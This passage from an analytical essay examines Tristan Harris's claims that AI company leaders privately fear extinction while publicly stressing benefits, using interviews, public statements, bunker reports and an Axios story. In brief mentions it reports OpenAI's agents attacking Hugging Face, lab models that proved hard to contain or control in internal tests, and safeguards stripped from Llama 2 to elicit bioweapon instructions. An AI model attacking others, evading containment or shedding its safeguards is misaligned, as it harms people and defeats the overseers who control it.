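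Williamson then backed down, perhaps too soon, and agreed that it didn't look great. Williamson had misremembered the lead-in, but Thiel's answer suggests that he was hesitating over whether people should stay in their present form, which is very different from wanting them gone. Harris's short version also leaves out Thiel's "Yes".

### What Jasmine Sun heard from researchers

Sun's work is a useful check on the friend's report, because she has done similar interviews and has explained how she did them. In the interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, she said she had held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading labs, some of them friends and others strangers. She asked them how AI would affect the world and how optimistic they were. She said it wasn't unusual for a researcher to put the chance of AI killing everybody at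 around 10%.

When Sun asked why they were building it anyway, the more common answer was that AI could end disease, make goods cheap and free people from drudgery, and that this was worth the risk. Harris's co-founder said something similar, but it is missing from the friend's summary. Sun also found a "pretty broad" determinism. Researchers told her that if they didn't build it, a rival would, and some thought they could at least make the result safer. Many also wanted a financial stake in AI before it wiped out other people's jobs.

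A smaller group held what Sun calls "successionist-lite" views, meaning that they didn't mind, or would even prefer, AIs making most of society's decisions. One man at a conference worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after AGI. Another influential person said he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Sun said that this wasn't a common belief within the labs. Sam Harris told Tristan Harris that he had met similar people, who were "agnostic" on whether it would be bad if machines destroyed everyone and robots took our place.

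Qureshi wondered whether it was all posturing by "tech bros". Sun thought this was a fair question. She said a lot of the talk about a "permanent underclass" of people without a stake in AI was an edgy joke, but she took it seriously because people were acting on it. A friend doing a PhD at Berkeley had told her that half of the friend's cohort were graduating early to take jobs at AI labs. That is evidence that researchers want money and security, but Sun gave no comparable example of anyone acting on a preference for AI rule.

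Sun's interviews therefore support the friend's claims about determinism much more than those about replacement. Both could be right, since the friend spoke to people at the very top and Sun mostly to researchers, and founders may hold stranger views than their staff. But the people she quoted were talking about who should be in charge, and a person can be content for AIs to govern without accepting human extinction.

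## The claim that leaders say one thing in private and another in public

Harris thinks the public would object to the gamble if people knew about it. He told Bartlett in November 2025 that the companies are "getting away with it" because most people don't know what is going on. When Bartlett asked whether he had heard worrying private conversations in the industry, Harris said "Absolutely" and added that there is "a different conversation happening publicly than the one that's happening privately" (The Singju Post, 2025).

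Harris didn't give an example at that point, but asked what Bartlett had heard. Bartlett said he usually heard such stories second-hand, from an old friend at a kitchen table who had met the head of one of the biggest AI companies. When he later watched the same executive on YouTube or a podcast, he noticed a "real public bias towards the abundance part", such as curing cancer. Harris agreed, and mentioned a universal high income and people no longer having to work. The contrast between private fear and public talk of cures is therefore largely Bartlett's second-hand observation, which Harris endorsed.

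Bartlett also mentioned a billionaire friend who thought that even a 5% chance of disaster was reason enough to stop. The friend told him that some AI company leaders privately put the chance much higher. One way to test that claim is to compare it with the leaders' published statements.

### What the leaders had already said openly

A leader who tells friends that the risk is large and tells the public that it is negligible is hiding a belief. Admitting the risk when asked but spending most interviews on benefits such as cures for diseases can also mislead an audience, but it is much less serious. A leader who sounded frightened in 2015 and cheerful in 2025 may have changed their mind.

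All the statements below came before Harris's interview with Bartlett.

| Date | Leader | Public statement |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Elon Musk | Compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" |
| February 2015 | Sam Altman | Wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" |
| June 2015 | Sam Altman | Said AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime |
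| January 2023 | Sam Altman | Described the bad case as "lights out for all of us" |
| March 2023 | Elon Musk | Signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| May 2023 | Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis | Signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
| October 2023 | Dario Amodei | Put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25% |
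| September 2025 | Dario Amodei | Gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" |

The May 2023 statement came from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Amodei is the hardest leader to accuse of hiding a belief. Two months before Bartlett told his story, Amodei had publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, five times the friend's 5%, though his figure could include disasters short of extinction. In 2024 he wrote an essay about the benefits, *Machines of Loving Grace*, but he opened it by explaining that he talks about risk so much that people mistake him for a pessimist.

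Altman fits the description of someone who stresses the benefits. He made the "lights out" remark in the same month that Harris says insiders were calling him, but by June 2025, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he was writing mostly about abundance and much less about the safety problems. He may also have changed his mind about regulation. In May 2023 he proposed to the Senate a new agency to license powerful models, and two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". An outsider can't tell whether his beliefs, his commercial interests or the politics had changed.

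Hassabis signed the statement and told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that the risk was "non-zero" and probably "non-negligible". Like Altman, he also often talks about cures and scientific discovery. Musk kept warning people about the risk but changed his response to it, founding his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. Even Bartlett credited Musk with honesty.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta didn't sign the extinction statement. He could be hiding a fear, but Harris hasn't offered any evidence that he is. The same is true of anyone else who has never voiced much worry.

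Harris seems to know that leaders have said more in public about risk than his claim suggests. In April 2026 he and Sam Harris agreed that Altman and Musk had once been as worried as anyone, and he asked what was going on in the mind of someone "who used to speak publicly about all the risks", which is a question about people who changed. Harris also quoted Altman's 2015 remark, but The Singju Post quotes him as saying that "we'll" make some great companies in the meantime. Altman had said only that there would be great companies, so Harris's wording makes a bleak joke sound more like a plan to build them.

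Harris does have some independent support. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton said on the podcast *One Decision* that many people in big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly", though he named Hassabis as someone who understood the danger and wanted to act on it. Signing one sentence in 2023 also required very little of a chief executive. Someone who hears a leader only in an interview about curing cancer could easily miss that the leader considers extinction possible.

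Unlike Harris's stories, the public statements also leave out how much danger leaders would accept. Amodei's 25% is only an estimate of the danger, whereas the co-founder in Harris's 80/20 story supposedly said how much was acceptable. If leaders are keeping something from the public, it may be how much risk they would accept more than how much they think there is.

### "I think some of them are lying"

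Tristan Harris went further in the April 2026 interview. When Sam Harris said he couldn't understand well-informed people who claimed not to be worried about anything, Tristan Harris replied, "I think some of them are lying." He then said that some of them were building bunkers, at first with "I think" and a sentence later without it.

It is hard to tell whom Tristan Harris meant. Sam Harris had just mentioned Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who has dismissed fears of extinction for years. Tristan Harris had listed the optimists in *The AI Doc*, including the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. He didn't accuse either man of lying or of owning a bunker. But in the Williamson interview, published about a week earlier, he had said that "the AI company leaders are building bunkers", and then that a lot of wealthy people were. The optimists, the company leaders and the wealthy are three different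 groups, and most of the company leaders had said publicly that they were worried.

Harris gave no names or evidence in either conversation. In the second he was introducing a slogan, "Don't build bunkers, write laws". The Singju Post then wrote in its introduction that AI chief executives are "reportedly building bunkers", which sounds as though Harris had cited a news report.

In *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's Top-Secret Hawaii Compound*, Guthrie Scrimgeour (2023) described plans for an underground shelter of about 5,000 square feet with its own energy and food supplies. Zuckerberg later played it down as "a little shelter" and compared it to a basement. He is the closest match for Harris's description, since he has expressed little fear of AI, but Scrimgeour didn't report that AI was the reason for the shelter.

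Altman told Tad Friend (2016), in *Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny*, that his preparations for disaster included guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur he could fly to. He listed an attack by AI, a synthetic virus and nuclear war among the disasters he and his friends discussed. Karen Hao (2025), in *Empire of AI*, reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues in 2023 that they would build a bunker before releasing AGI. That remark was private, but Sutskever had signed the extinction statement, so he was not presenting himself as an optimist in public.

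Even a confirmed bunker would be weak evidence of its owner's view of AI. Rich people in Silicon Valley were preparing for riots, pandemics and war long before ChatGPT. Suppose 40% of billionaires who secretly expect an AI disaster would build a shelter, as would 30% of those who don't. If you started with a 50% belief that a particular billionaire secretly expected one, learning about a shelter should raise that to only about 57% (0.4 ÷ 0.7). A shelter is also poor protection against an AI that can outthink everyone, as Altman pointed out in 2023 when the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern asked about his preparations.

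In the same answer as his accusation of lying, Harris offered two other explanations for the optimists' attitude. Some look past the coming upheaval to the prosperity they expect afterwards, and point out that 1945 is barely a blip on a chart of global GDP. Others can't see a danger because their salary depends on not seeing it. People in either group could be sincere, and Harris didn't explain how he tells them apart from the liars.

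### Who gains from talk of doom?

Others suspect the opposite, that leaders exaggerate their fears. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. In September 2026 he said that the AI leaders spreading "doomsday narratives" were irresponsible and "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He also said there was a "0% chance" of an AI doomsday. CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026) summarized his view that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years are "irresponsible and not based on science".

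Huang's 0% referred to the chance of AI ending the world by 2030, as Dina (2026) reported in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Someone could agree with that estimate and still worry about 2040. Dina also noted that only weeks earlier Huang had said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. These positions aren't strictly contradictory, because he could think that a lab that feels out of control should slow down even though no lab is about to end the world.

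LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation in October 2023, saying that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying for rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download and modify. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel had coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product and turns them into threats. Harris is open to this criticism when he repeats insiders' talk of building a god, though the criticism was stronger in 2023 than after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

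If frightening people were simply good for business, more of the industry would be doing it. Nvidia benefits when its customers build quickly. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that supporters of open-weight models were "far less keen" on a slowdown than the leading Western labs, and that both President Trump and the Chinese authorities had dismissed the fears. Many powerful people, then, would rather the public stayed calm. The timing also counts against the marketing theory. Musk's "demon" remark and both of Altman's 2015 warnings came before OpenAI was founded that December, so neither man was using them to sell its products.

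A speaker's motive doesn't show whether a warning is true, whichever side the speaker is on. An executive might sincerely fear AI and also see that strict rules would hurt smaller rivals. Huang might lose billions from a slowdown and still be right about 2030.

### Zuckerberg's answer, and the charge of alarmism

At least one leader has answered Harris in person. On 13 September 2023, Senator Chuck Schumer brought more than 20 technology executives and advocates to a closed forum on AI in Washington. Harris said there that his team had spent $800 and a few hours removing the safeguards from Llama 2, Meta's open model, and that the altered model then produced instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that the same information was available to anyone online, according to two unnamed people cited in a Washington Post story carried by the Press Herald.

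Meta declined to comment on the exchange. In his prepared remarks, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) agreed that Congress should "engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards". Harris said afterwards that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe'".

Later accounts added details to the story. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*, which was partly written by software, relayed a March 2024 account from Politico in which Zuckerberg found the information with a Google search and the room laughed. An unnamed official said it "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". Politico (2024) had interviewed more than three dozen people and granted many of them anonymity. Readers who distrust Harris's unnamed insiders have the same reason to be careful with this official's mocking remark.

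Zuckerberg had a reasonable point, because a model adds little danger if it only repeats what a search engine finds. But a model can also explain a difficult step, correct a mistake and answer follow-up questions. Settling the argument would require comparing people using the model with people using only the internet, and neither man is reported to have cited such a test. The exchange was about Llama 2 and has no bearing on what leaders say in private. Harris's stories about private conversations name nobody, so no particular executive has much reason to answer them.

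Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, made a different criticism at the same forum. She tried to steer the discussion away from AI that works too well for its makers to control, and towards systems that fail when people use them. She said GPT-4's good score on a medical school entrance exam didn't make it suitable for medical use. Harris often cites exam scores as evidence of a leap in capability, so her warning applies to him, although she wasn't reported as naming him.

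Harris has been answering the charge of alarmism since at least June 2023. "I don't want to alarm people," he told NPR (2023), and then said the public needed an honest assessment of the risk to reduce it. He said he knew many people inside AI companies who didn't know how to safely manage even what already existed. He also dislikes the word "doomer". He told Sam Harris that nobody would use it for an engineer worried about a nuclear plant melting down.

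That is a fair reply when he is describing a published test or a risk that leaders have acknowledged. It doesn't justify the bunker story, an alarming claim about other people's behavior that he gave listeners no way to check. Nobody could correct a story about an unnamed founder the way the Center for Humane Technology corrected his statement that GPT-3 couldn't find security flaws in code. The Center made that correction in its notes to an episode about the Senate forum.

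Harris raised the charge that he profits from fear in the Williamson interview. He said that his speaking fees all go to his nonprofit and that he made no money from *The AI Doc* or *The Social Dilemma*. If that is right, it answers the simplest version of the charge, but his organization still benefits from the fees and the attention, and he would lose standing if the danger turned out to be small. He tells audiences to consider incentives when they judge optimists, and they can reasonably do the same with him. American nonprofits have to publish financial returns, so readers can at least check the part about money.

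### Insiders who can be questioned

By the autumn of 2026, the public could learn that some insiders were afraid without relying on Harris. Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic in September, and on September 15 Martindale reported an Anthropic whistleblower's warning that AI could "kill us all" by 2030. In October, former insiders appeared before the New York City Council. People who speak in public can be wrong or hold a grudge, but reporters can ask them what they saw and the company can reply. The people who called Harris in January 2023 have never faced that scrutiny.

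On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

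Axios included the companies' side, which Harris's anecdotes lack. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

This is much better evidence that people inside the labs are worried than Harris's stories are, but it is evidence about employees. Harris's claim is about leaders, and a chief executive who disagrees with frightened staff isn't lying. The report also points to another gap between private and public, which exists whatever leaders privately believe. The companies had tested models that outsiders couldn't use, so they knew things about the danger that the public couldn't find out. They could narrow that gap by publishing the results or letting independent evaluators do so.
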